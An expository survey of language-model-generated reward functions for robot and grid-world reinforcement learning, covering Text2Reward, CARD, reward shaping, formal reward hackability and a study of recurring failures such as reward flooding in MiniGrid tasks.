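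Xie and colleagues also moved policies for Pick Cube and Stack Cube from the simulator to a real Franka Panda arm. They used a depth camera and an image-segmentation model to estimate where the cubes were, and the transfer required only minor calibration and added random noise. They present videos of the results but no success rate for the real arm.

In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) reran Text2Reward as a baseline with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and wrote the comments themselves. Its average success rate on seven Meta-World tasks was 74.2%, compared with 99.3% for hand-written dense rewards and 69.6% for the sparse reward. On the three tasks that Xie and colleagues had also used, the average was 93%. On Hammer and Peg Insert, where the robot has to grasp and align objects, the success rates were 32% and 33%. The 2023 result may therefore depend as much on which Meta-World tasks were tested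 as on the method. On a real arm, with twenty attempts per task, the Text2Reward policies opened a drawer 75% of the time, turned a dial 45% of the time and drove in a nail 25% of the time.

### Getting the robot to let go

Stack Cube was the main test of human feedback. The robot has to put cube A on cube B and let go. The few-shot code in the published example already described this correctly. It gave a reward of 5 per step when the cube was in place, at rest and released, and at most 3 when the robot was still holding it there. The trained robot nevertheless stacked the cube and held on. To get the 5, it first had to let go and lose the rewards for holding and placing the cube, and it hadn't learned that this was worthwhile.

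The comment was that the robot should release cube A after stacking it. GPT-4 raised the reward for a released cube to 10 and the reward for a held one to 5, so the difference grew from 2 to 5. The robot then succeeded some of the time. The next comment was a request for a "denser reward to complete the task more stably". GPT-4 added rewards for holding cube A on the way and a penalty for still holding it once it was in place. It also added a reward for moving an empty gripper towards the top of cube B, which doesn't help with the task but apparently did no harm.

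After the two rounds, the success rate in the few-shot condition had risen from zero to one. Xie and colleagues repeated this with three few-shot and three zero-shot starting programs, and comments helped the zero-shot programs much less. They explain that feedback can improve weak starting code only to a limited extent. For example, a comment about letting go of the cube helps little if the robot can't yet pick it up.

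Text2Reward says that users need no knowledge of programming or reinforcement learning, since they see only the videos and the learning curve. But the researchers wrote the comments themselves, and someone without that knowledge would be unlikely to ask for a denser reward. The experiment shows that a language model can repair a reward function using comments from people who know what one is. Some of the feedback in the Eureka experiment with comments also depended on having read the code.

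### Two ways to lie down

The other feedback case started with the instruction "Control the Ant to lie down." GPT-4's reward was

R = −z − 0.1 × |v|² − 0.01 × |a|²,

where z is the height of the robot's torso, v its velocity and a the vector of motor torques. The robot earns the most by getting its torso close to the ground and keeping still, and it learned to do so. By the words of the instruction, it had done the task. But it lay the wrong way up for the user, who commented that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the next policy lay the way the user wanted.

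The code had no mistake, but the instruction "lie down" allows at least two kinds of behaviour, and the user wanted only one. Because the reward doesn't mention orientation, the result depended on which behaviour the training run happened to find, or on a small difference in how low the torso can get on each side. In Stack Cube, by contrast, the instruction defined success, and the comments helped the agent achieve it.

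To state the task as a set of acceptable policies, Alice would have had to decide whether the final orientation mattered. If she had listed only policies that end in the right orientation, the others would have had to score lower. A sentence is far easier to write because it leaves such decisions open, but its writer may not notice which ones. The user probably hadn't thought about orientation before seeing the video.

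The comment was also imprecise and, taken literally, contradicts itself, since a torso with its top down has its bottom up. GPT-4 interpreted it as the user intended, as the user could see from the next video. A new video is a better check than a more carefully worded comment, but it shows only the behaviour the agent happened to learn, in the situations filmed.

Xie and colleagues give another example of the same problem. A user who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door. Both work, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the cabinet. Xie and colleagues also describe instructions that are clear enough to a person but too hard to learn from, such as "clean up the desk". Here a comment can supply the missing steps of picking up the items and then putting them in the drawer.

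Other systems try to work out what an instruction means before training. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model receives the command "Stay away" and a recording of a person steering the robot around a table. It compares the recording with the shortest path and concludes that the command means "Stay away from the table." *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to detect ambiguous instructions and clarify them in dialogue with the user. This raised the average success rate of real robots from 69.6% to 97.1%. Those robots followed instructions directly rather than learning from generated rewards, but the gain suggests that many failures can come from unclear instructions alone. Neither approach would necessarily have helped with the ant, since someone first has to suspect that its orientation matters.

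Comments can also ask for something that the code cannot express. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that reward code can be precise as a program and still miss the intended behaviour if the available variables leave out something important. If the experts who wrote the Ant class had left out orientation, GPT-4 could not have acted on the comment directly.

The more recent *ROSETTA* (Srivastava et al., 2026) relies on human comments even more than Text2Reward does. It turns free-form remarks into reward code as a person's wishes change from one remark to the next. Across 116 preferences, the robots succeeded 87% of the time, and people were satisfied with 86% of the results.

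### CARD: a test in place of the viewer

Each comment in Text2Reward requires a full training run and a person's attention. In Ni and colleagues' rerun, the calls to the language model cost about two cents per task, but the whole process took 5.7 hours on average. Xie and colleagues had suggested checking what the code means before training on it. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) introduced CARD, a system that does this and has no human viewer.

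CARD consists of a Coder, which is a language model, and an Evaluator, which turns results into text for the Coder. Its loop has five steps:

1. The Coder writes a reward from the environment description and the instruction.
2. An agent trains on it. CARD stores the resulting trajectories, and the simulator marks each one as a success or a failure.
3. CARD computes how much total reward the stored trajectories earn under the current code. The test is whether successful ones earn more than failed ones.
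4. If the code passes, the agent trains on it, and the Evaluator reports how training went and what happened in individual trajectories. If it fails, CARD skips the training and the Evaluator reports the failed comparison.
5. The Coder revises the code, and CARD returns to step 3.

Eureka also feeds numbers from training back to the model, but it trains on every candidate that runs, whereas CARD can discard a bad revision after computing a few sums. As the pseudocode stands, though, CARD's loop ends with a revision, so it returns a reward it has neither tested nor trained on unless the user adds a final check.

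On 10 of 12 manipulation tasks, CARD's rewards did as well as expert rewards or better.

CARD checks whether successful runs earn more reward than failed ones, which is the same kind of constraint as Abel and colleagues' trajectory orderings. But CARD doesn't solve for a reward that meets these constraints. It can only check a reward that the Coder has already written, using the trajectories it has. If the first reward never leads to a success, CARD has no successful run to compare.

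Under the staged reward from Text2Reward, a failed run can earn more than a successful one. A robot that holds the cube just below the target height for 100 steps earns nearly 300. A robot that spends 80 steps 0.2 m from the cube, then grabs it and holds it at the target height for the last 20, earns about 120, even if lifting takes no time. The reward is still sound as long as runs continue after success, because a robot that lifts the cube quickly earns far more than either. The test can therefore reject a good reward, and it can also pass a bad one because training may lead the agent to behaviour that isn't among the stored trajectories.

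CARD has no human viewer, so it depends on the simulator's definition of success. Manipulation benchmarks include one, but the six walking tasks in the Text2Reward paper did not, so people had to watch the videos. Even with a definition, the test compares successes only with failures. If the simulator counts the ant as lying down whenever its torso is low and still, both orientations are successes, and CARD has no reason to change the reward. A cabinet also counts as open if the robot opened it by the edge of its door. Someone could add orientation or damage to the definition of success, but they would have to anticipate the problem before seeing it happen.

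## One three-state task solved both ways

CARD compares only the trajectories it has stored. In a small, fully known environment, a designer can compare every policy, including ones no agent has tried. The following invented task is small enough to work out by hand.

The agent starts in state A, and the run ends at state G. In A the agent can go forward to state B or stay. In B it can go forward to G or back to A. Every action has its intended effect, and γ is 0.99. Alice accepts only the policy that goes forward in both A and B.

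Two states with two actions each give four deterministic policies, but the two that stay in A behave identically because the agent never acts in B. That leaves three behaviours: going straight to G, moving between A and B forever, and staying in A.

### The solver's reward

The linear program for a set of acceptable policies (SOAP) needs the discounted visits of the good policy and of the fringe. Here the fringe consists of the shuttling policy and one policy that stays in A.

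| Behaviour | A, stay | A, forward | B, back | B, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Shuttle | 0 | 50.25 | 49.75 | 0 |
| Stay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shuttling agent goes forward from A on every second step, so that entry is 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, or 1 / (1 − 0.9801). Call the four unknown rewards w, x, y and z, in the order of the columns. The program looks for the largest ε that satisfies

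50.25x + 49.75y + ε ≤ x + 0.99z

100w + ε ≤ x + 0.99z

with every reward between −1 and 1. A high z helps in both constraints, and low values of w and y help in one each. The reward x appears on both sides, but in the first constraint it counts about 50 times on the left and once on the right, so it should be low too. The solution is −1 for every action except the one that reaches G, which gets +1. Going straight to G then has value −1 + 0.99 = −0.01, the other two behaviours have value −100, and ε is 99.99. No other choice of rewards achieves this margin.

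This reward ranks all policies in the same order as the ordinary goal reward, which is 1 for reaching G and 0 otherwise. It equals the goal reward multiplied by 101, plus potential-based shaping with a potential of 100 in A and B and 0 at G. Every step that doesn't reach G earns 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, and the last step earns 101 − 100 = 1. The value of any policy is therefore 101 times its value under the goal reward, minus 100, which preserves the order. No constraint required this, and in larger tasks the program's reward may rank the bad policies quite differently from how Alice would.

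### A bonus for every move

A language model asked for a dense reward might plausibly write code that pays 1 at the goal and 0.02 for every move from one state to another. The bonus is only a fiftieth of the goal reward, but it changes the optimal policy:

- Going straight to G is worth 0.02 + 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0298.
- Shuttling is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0.
- Staying is worth 0.

The agent should never go to G. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a generated reward with a bonus of exactly this size for each forward step, and an agent that walked in circles to collect the bonus.

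For a general bonus b, shuttling is better if

b / (1 − γ) > b + γ(1 + b).

Subtracting b(1 + γ) from both sides leaves bγ² / (1 − γ) > γ, so shuttling earns the higher return when b > (1 − γ) / γ. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.0101, half the bonus in the code. With γ = 0.9 it is 0.111, and the same code would be safe. Whether the bonus is too large therefore depends on γ, which may not appear in the reward code.

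An obvious fix is to give the bonus only for forward moves. Shuttling is then worth 0.02 × 50.25 = 1.005, slightly less than 1.0298. A bonus of 0.0206 would make shuttling optimal again.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem without such a narrow margin. Let the potential Φ be 0.5 in B and 0 in A and G. Moving from A to B then adds 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 to the reward, and leaving B in either direction subtracts 0.5. One trip from A to B and back adds 0.495 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0. Going straight to G gives a return of 0.495 + 0.99 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.99, the same as under the sparse reward.

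Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general reason. Along any trajectory of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

A single move in a loop can still earn a positive amount, as the move from A to B does. But over an unlimited run, the first term goes to zero and the second is the same for every policy.

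The first term matters when runs end. A terminal state such as G should have potential 0, but a time limit may still stop the agent in a state with a nonzero potential. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that this can change the optimal policy. If Φ(B) were 2 and runs stopped after five steps, the shuttling agent would end in B with 0.99⁵ × 2 = 1.90, almost twice what it would get for going to G.

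A generated reward can also have the potential-based form. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) shows a small vision language model two images of the environment at a time and asks which is closer to the goal. It trains a potential function on the answers, sets it to 0 in terminal states and caps it at 0.9, just below the goal reward of 1. Wrong answers can slow learning but leave the optimal policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma points out that generated programs that replace the task reward have no such guarantee. Müller and Kudenko's method still needs a correct task reward, so it automates reward shaping but not the definition of the task.

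### When a fitness score catches the mistake

Suppose a search like Eureka's scores each policy by F, the share of runs that reach G. If training on the faulty code finds the optimal policy, the agent shuttles and F is 0. Any candidate whose agent sometimes reaches G then scores higher, and the search drops the faulty code without anyone finding the error. But if every candidate has the same kind of bonus, they may all score 0, leaving the search no better candidate to select.

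The faulty code can also get a good score. Training may stop after the agent has learned to reach G but before it discovers that shuttling earns more reward. Training runs may also be too short for shuttling to be the best behaviour. In a run of T steps, shuttling earns 2 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ), which exceeds 1.0298 only when T is at least 72. If runs last 50 steps, going straight to G is the best of the three behaviours, and the code can get a perfect score. Someone who later reuses the code with longer runs may get an agent that shuttles.

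The choice of checkpoint can also hide the error. An agent that picks its actions at random reaches G after six steps on average and almost always within 50, so F is close to 1 before training begins. Scoring the best checkpoint of each training run, as Ma and colleagues did in their final comparison, could therefore give the faulty code a nearly perfect score even if the trained agent never reaches G.

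If F measured distance travelled instead, which would suit a running task, the search would prefer the faulty code to a correct one.

### Checking the code itself

In a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, nobody needs to train an agent to find out whether a Markov reward is correct. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the fact that any such reward reduces to a table with one number for each state and action:

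R(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′),

where T gives the transition probabilities and the sum covers all next states s′. To check a generated program, a designer runs it on every possible transition, averages the results in this way, and multiplies the table by the same visitation vectors that the linear program uses.

For the code with the 0.02 bonus, the table contains 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 1.02. The first constraint limits ε to at most 1.0298 − 2.0 = −0.97, and a negative margin means the code fails. The calculation is the same whether a language model, a person or a solver produced the reward. It involves no optimisation, and the fringe argument limits the number of policies to compare.

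If the code fails, the designer can use a linear program to find the smallest repair. The designer fixes the margin, say at 0.1, and minimises the sum of the absolute changes to the table, which is still a linear problem. Here only the language model's reward for going back needs to change, from 0.02 to about −0.0015.

Most of the tasks in the Eureka and Text2Reward experiments can't be checked this way. Joint angles and speeds are continuous, so the table would need infinitely many rows. Even rounding each of 20 variables to one of ten values would leave 10²⁰ states. The check also requires the transition probabilities, which nobody knows exactly for a physical robot. A simulator can estimate a policy's value, but only if someone runs that policy in it.

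Generated code may also have memory. Wang and colleagues give each reward function a dictionary that persists for the whole run, so the code can reward a milestone only once. The designer can add this memory to the state, as with a reward machine, but each yes-or-no entry can double the number of states, so ten entries can multiply it by 1,024.

Checking the reward code requires a formal statement of the task. Even in a tiny environment with known transitions, a solver can only compute which policy the code makes optimal. Someone still has to decide whether that policy is acceptable, and a sentence such as "lie down" may be too vague to determine this.

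### When two rewards can disagree

The check compares deterministic policies, but agents usually choose actions partly at random while they learn, and there are infinitely many such policies. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy reward can be safe across a whole set of policies.

They call two rewards R₁ and R₂ hackable relative to a set of policies in a given environment if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

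J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the values under the two rewards. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable. One reward may therefore treat two policies as equal when the other does not, as long as no pair has strictly opposite rankings. A reward is trivial on the set if it gives all the policies the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order.

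The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and all policies with close enough action probabilities. Two non-trivial rewards on such a set are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The condition holds for the set of all stochastic policies, the set of all policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the optimal value, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

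For any reward on a finite set of policies, however, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite MDP, by a second theorem there is another non-trivial reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it.

A smaller bonus in the three-state task shows the difference. Take the sparse reward as the true one, and let the code pay 0.005 per move, which is below the threshold:

| Behaviour | True value | Value under the code |
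|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Shuttle | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Leave A with probability 0.001 per step, then go to G | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The first three behaviours cover all deterministic policies. Among them, the code breaks a tie in the true reward but doesn't reverse any ranking, so the two rewards are unhackable on that set. The fourth behaviour is stochastic. It is better than shuttling under the true reward but worse under the code, so the two rewards are hackable on the set of all stochastic policies. An agent that switched from the fourth behaviour to shuttling would earn more reward from the code while doing worse at the task.

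The two rewards still conflict when only nearly optimal policies are considered. Under the code, an agent that occasionally turns back in B can do better than one that equally often waits in A, even though turning back delays the goal by two steps and waiting delays it by one. Going straight to G is still optimal under both rewards, so two rewards can be hackable in this sense even if a perfect optimiser would behave correctly with either.

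The reason for the difference is geometric. If we again treat policies as points, as in Miura's result, a reward is a direction that ranks the points by how far they lie along it. If the points fill a region, two directions that differ within that region always disagree about the order of some pair. If there are only finitely many points, we can usually turn the direction until two of them tie, without reversing the order of any pair.

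*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small but necessary correction to the second theorem by adding the condition that the points must not all lie on one line. If there are only two distinct behaviours, for example, every non-trivial reward must rank one above the other, so any two non-trivial rewards either agree or rank them in opposite orders.

The definition is very strict. It counts any reversal, however small, even between two terrible policies and regardless of whether training would ever lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that a hackable pair doesn't guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too strict, because a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. This is true in the stochastic case but not the finite one. The objection is still fair, because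 learning agents do use stochastic policies, and a definition that puts the 0.005 bonus in the same class as the 0.02 bonus doesn't much help someone choose between them.

### How the solver's reward can fail

The linear program guarantees that an optimal agent will behave acceptably if Alice's list and the model of the environment are both right. The program can't test either assumption.

Suppose Alice mistakenly lists the shuttling policy as the only good one. The program then returns +1 for moving between A and B and −1 for reaching G, and the margin is still 99.99. A wide margin shows only that the reward separates the listed policies from the others, whether or not Alice listed the right ones. Her list also can't cover anything the states leave out, such as whether a vase in B is still intact.

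An error in the model can turn a correct list into a bad reward. Suppose the robot's controls are reversed in B, so that "forward" leads to A and "back" leads to G. The solver's table still gives +1 for choosing "forward" in B. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B earns −1 and +1 in turn, for a value of −0.50. An agent that goes to G earns −1 on both steps, for a value of −1.99. The optimal policy is therefore to keep moving between A and B, repeatedly collecting the reward meant for reaching G but never reaching it.

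In the model, choosing "forward" in B and arriving at G were the same event, so rewarding either had the same effect. With the wrong wiring, one can happen without the other. If Alice attaches the +1 to arriving at G instead, the reward works under either wiring. Other errors are harmless even with the original table. If the forward move in B failed half the time and sent the agent back to A, going forward would still be optimal.

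*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of the main theorem for errors of this kind. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two sets of transition probabilities. Some pair of policies has opposite rankings under the two sets, unless both sets rank all stochastic policies in the same order or one makes all policies equally good. Here, even restricting the policies to a finite set does not avoid this problem in general.

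The paper also gives a limit on how large such a reversal can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability after any action. With γ = 0.9, values range from 0 to 10, and each policy's value in the model differs from its value in the real environment by at most about 0.8. With γ = 0.99, as in the three-state task, values range from 0 to 100, and the limit rises to about 50. The limit is tight, so in the worst case a 1% error in the model can reverse a preference as large as half the range of values.

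## Generated rewards that fail in grid worlds

The agent that walked in circles to collect 0.02 per step comes from a study in which Wang and colleagues had a language model write rewards for 13 tasks and catalogued the failures. Nine tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and four from the physics simulator MuJoCo. The researchers argue that designing rewards this way is mostly debugging, because first attempts often fail, but in recurring ways that a few simple measurements can often detect and help repair. Their data support the claim about recurring failures better than the claim about measurements.

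### Tasks that pay only at the end

In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. As *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, it earns nothing for the key or the door. According to the Farama Foundation, whose website documents MiniGrid, a successful run earns

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

and a failed run earns 0. The agent sees only a window of 7 × 7 cells, and it has separate actions for turning and moving forward. On the 8 × 8 grid, an untrained agent rarely gets through all three stages by chance, so it has very little to learn from.

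In KeyCorridor, the agent has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, and the key is in a random room, according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page. *LESSON* (2023) describes two tasks that need no key. In LavaGap, the agent has to pass through a narrow opening in a strip of deadly lava. In FourRooms, the agent and the goal start at random places in four connected rooms.

Wang and colleagues trained agents with PPO and γ = 0.99 under five conditions:

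- the sparse reward alone
- one-shot generation, which uses the first reward code the model writes
- generated code after up to three revisions
- a reward written by people
- an exploration bonus that pays the agent for unfamiliar states and uses no knowledge of the task

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote a new reward function for each run. The main results average ten runs per condition. Training on the grid tasks lasted 3,000 episodes, and the score is the success rate over the last 100.

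### Reward code with a memory

At each step, the reward function receives the observation, the action, the original reward, the agent's position, the object the agent is carrying and a short text about events such as an opened door. Its memory is a dictionary that is emptied at the start of each episode. The model is prompted to keep the original reward and add one-time bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 for subgoals.

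Wang and colleagues point out that one-time bonuses resemble potential-based shaping. If the potential is the sum of the bonuses earned so far, say 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, true potential-based shaping would also subtract 0.005 at every step after the door opens and the whole 0.5 when the agent reaches the goal. The generated code leaves out these deductions, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover it. In DoorKey the omission probably does little harm, because every successful run must earn both bonuses and no run can earn either twice.

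The revision procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes a reward function. A program tests it on dummy inputs and lets the model retry up to three times if the code fails.
2. PPO trains an agent on it for 500 episodes, the trial run.
3. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the revisions stop.
4. Otherwise, a program compares the trial's success rate and mean reward per episode with fixed thresholds and writes any warnings that apply.
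5. The model receives the old code, the two numbers, the warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and it writes a new version.
6. After at most three trials, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes on the latest version.

The warnings have these thresholds:

| Warning | Mean reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 10% |
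| Plateau | Any | Between 10% and 70%, and rising by less than 5 points after more than 1,000 episodes |

The plateau warning cannot appear in a trial of 500 episodes. The procedure also has no equivalent of Eureka's selection step. A third revision goes into full training without a trial of its own, even if an earlier version did well.

### Flooding and interface errors

One of the most damaging failures is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In DoorKey-8×8, the circling agent's task, fifty forward steps at 0.02 each earn as much as the largest possible reward for reaching the goal. The agent succeeded in about 5% of episodes. In the three-state task, a per-step bonus just over half as large was enough to make endless movement optimal.

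Another reward for the same task has a less obvious version of the problem. It gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, each only once. It also gave 0.01 per step while the agent held the key and the door was closed. With γ = 0.99, 29 more steps of holding the key are worth as much as the door bonus, so an agent that hasn't yet discovered the goal does better by leaving the door closed. The model included the per-step reward even though the prompt asked for one-time bonuses.

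Wang and colleagues use this reward to illustrate revision. The agent succeeded in 29% of episodes in the first trial, 67% in the second and 78% in the third. After the last revision and full training, it succeeded in 99%. The model had removed the reward for holding the key, raised the door bonus to 0.3 and added a penalty for staying in one cell for more than 60 steps.

The paper also says the final code tracks the agent's progress across the grid to guide exploration. The printed code records the furthest position reached in each room but never uses these records in the reward, which consists only of two one-time bonuses and a penalty for standing still. Full training also lasted six times as long as a trial, so the last revision may have contributed little to the rise from 78% to 99%.

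None of the three warnings could have appeared in this example under the published thresholds. The success rate was never below 20%, which rules out the first two, and the trials were too short for the third. The model had only the code, the two numbers and the fixed list of mistakes, which begins with a warning against per-step bonuses.

The other common failure is code that misuses the environment's interface. In MiniGrid, action 0 means "turn left" and action 2 means "move forward", but the generated code sometimes treated the numbers as directions on the map. It also referred to fields that the environment does not provide. Better documentation largely solves this. When Wang and colleagues later used a prompt with a complete description of the interface, every reward function passed an automatic check for such errors. That check covers only the names of fields and the numbers of actions,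 so a function can pass it and still reward the wrong thing.

A third type, bonuses too small to help, was rare and hard to tell apart from ordinary training failure. The researchers labeled each function with a failure type, then had a language model label the same functions. When the model chose one of the two common types, its label matched theirs in 32 of 34 cases. Across all categories, the labels matched 71.4% of the time. No independent person checked the labels.

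### Where revision helped and where it did not

These are the average success rates in percent for six of the nine grid tasks:

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
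| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On two of the remaining tasks, no reward raised the success rate above 1%. The last one, DoorKey on a 5 × 5 grid, is easy enough that agents learn it from the sparse reward. One-shot rewards lowered the success rate there from about 100% to 85.3%.

The gains are largest where the task has clear milestones and the agent almost never receives the sparse reward. FourRooms has no milestone before the goal, so there is no obvious event to reward. People did no better than the model there, and their reward had the lowest success rate of the four.

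Wang and colleagues have also reported very different figures for LavaGap: 64.3% for one-shot rewards and 88.8% for revised ones. The results on that task are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

The exploration bonus had a success rate of 0.1% on DoorKey-8×8, and two other settings of its strength did not raise the rate above 1%. On the 5×5 grid, cutting the bonus to a tenth of its original strength raised the success rate from about 13% to 100%. A baseline can therefore do poorly because of one badly chosen number, and this may also be true of the hand-written reward for KeyCorridor.

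### How much the diagnosis adds

Revised rewards could differ from one-shot rewards because the revised condition had up to 1,500 extra training episodes, more attempts at the code and more advice in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these causes.

Extra training explains little of the revised rewards' advantage on DoorKey-8×8. Agents trained for 4,500 episodes in total reached 4.7% with the sparse reward and 57.9% with one-shot rewards. On KeyCorridor, however, the longer training raised agents' results with one-shot rewards from 31.2% to 54.8%, closing more than 40% of the gap to the revised rewards.

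To test the advice, Wang and colleagues took parts of the feedback away. One version of the revision prompt contained only the success rate, the mean reward and a request for something better. Another added the fixed list of common mistakes but left out the warnings about the particular trial:

| Feedback for revisions | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
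| Numbers, fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, the list alone accounts for most of the improvement. The list is the same for every task and trial, so it does not diagnose individual failures. The 95% confidence intervals for the further gain from the warnings include zero on both tasks (−1.8 to 30.3 points and −13.6 to 46.7 points). On DoorKey-8×8, 9.9 of the 10 points gained come from one of the ten runs, which reached 1% without the warnings and 100% with them. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that warnings can rescue difficult cases, but the difference could equally come from one unlucky reward function.

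If a fixed list accounts for most of the improvement, a designer could put it into the first prompt and skip the revisions. Wang and colleagues therefore compared first and revised versions under matched prompts, using Haiku 4.5 and two more capable models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the six contrasts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. This doesn't prove that feedback from trials is useless, but the rise from 58.3% to 97.6% comes from comparing a prompt without the list to one with it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of diagnosis.

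### The writer or the training run

An agent can fail because the model wrote a bad reward or because training on a good reward went badly. If J is the success rate and f the reward function, the variance of J splits into two parts:

Var(J) = Var(E[J | f]) + E[Var(J | f)].

The first part measures how much reward functions differ in their average results. The second measures how much the results vary when the reward function stays the same. Revising the code can reduce only the first.

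Wang and colleagues estimated the shares by training on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds, for a total of 25 runs per task:

| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases in which a reward function works with some seeds but not others. Only the estimate in the first row is reasonably certain. The 95% interval for the reward function's share is 66% to 100% on DoorKey-8×8, but 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor.

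On DoorKey-8×8, then, most reward functions lead to success rates near either 0% or 100%. The one-shot results fit this pattern. Their standard deviation is 47 points, close to the 52 points that ten runs with the same average would have if each scored either 0% or 100%. This suggests that writing several rewards and keeping the best would take less effort than diagnosing failures. If each attempt works with probability 0.583, at least one of three works with probability 1 − 0.417³, or about 93%.

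Wang and colleagues ran this test with the same training budget as for revision. They had the model write three independent rewards, tried each for 500 episodes, and fully trained an agent on the best. The agent reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, almost exactly what the calculation predicts, and 24.3% on UnlockPickup, the same as revision. On KeyCorridor it reached 60.1%, compared with 86.7% for revision, but ten runs were too few to establish a difference between the methods on any of the three tasks.

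The MuJoCo results are also consistent with the table. On Reacher, one-shot rewards raised the success rate from 65.0% to 77.0%, and revising them brought no further gain. On Hopper, more training helped far more than a different reward. Agents with the default reward scored 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600, while no generated reward brought the average above 525.

### False alarms

The warning about reward hacking appears when the agent earns a lot of reward but seldom succeeds. This is true of the circling agent, but also of an agent that is halfway to solving the task. With bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, an agent that opens the door in every episode earns 0.5. If it also reaches the goal in one episode out of ten, its mean reward is above 0.5 and its success rate is below 20%. The language model then receives the warning, although the agent has learned two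 of the three stages and the code may need no change.

False alarms happened on the two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks don't define success, so the recorded success rate was always 0, while the reward per episode was around 2,000. The warning appeared after every trial, and the model removed useful parts of the reward in response. Wang and colleagues replaced the test with one that checks whether the reward falls or stalls during the trial. This stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly help the agents. The average score rose from 2,040 to 2,215 on HalfCheetah and fell from 525 to 472 on Hopper, but both changes were within the noise.

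For the grid tasks, Wang and colleagues removed one warning at a time and ran the procedure three times for each setting:

| Warnings in use | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 93% | 71% |
| Without reward hacking | 95% | 100% |
| Without weak shaping | 64% | 100% |
| Without plateau | 97% | 18% |

They conclude from the second row that the hacking warning probably gives false alarms on KeyCorridor and leads to harmful revisions. The last row gives reason to doubt this. The plateau warning could not have appeared in these trials, so removing it could not have affected the results, yet the success rate fell by 53 points. The 29-point rise from removing the hacking warning may also be due to chance.

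Wang and colleagues ran the standard procedure on KeyCorridor several more times as a baseline for other tests. The ten main runs averaged 86.7%, while the smaller sets, of three to five runs each, averaged 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. All the runs together average about 60%, close to the result for picking the best of three. The result for DoorKey-8×8 is much more reliable, because its sets stayed between 93% and 100%.

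Wang and colleagues also tested the interface by removing the text about events. The success rate on KeyCorridor was 86.8% without the text, compared with 55.2% in new runs with it. They suggest that messages about irrelevant objects misled the model, but the results vary too much for five runs per condition to confirm this.

### Why short trials misrank rewards

Both revision and selection depend on trial runs, and a trial can be too short to tell a good reward from a bad one. On KeyCorridor, with three runs per trial length, the final success rate was 49% with trials of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. On DoorKey-8×8, one of the three runs with 300-episode trials failed completely. Three runs are weak evidence, but short trials should be unreliable because hardly any agent succeeds early in training, whatever its reward, so the differences in score are mostly luck.

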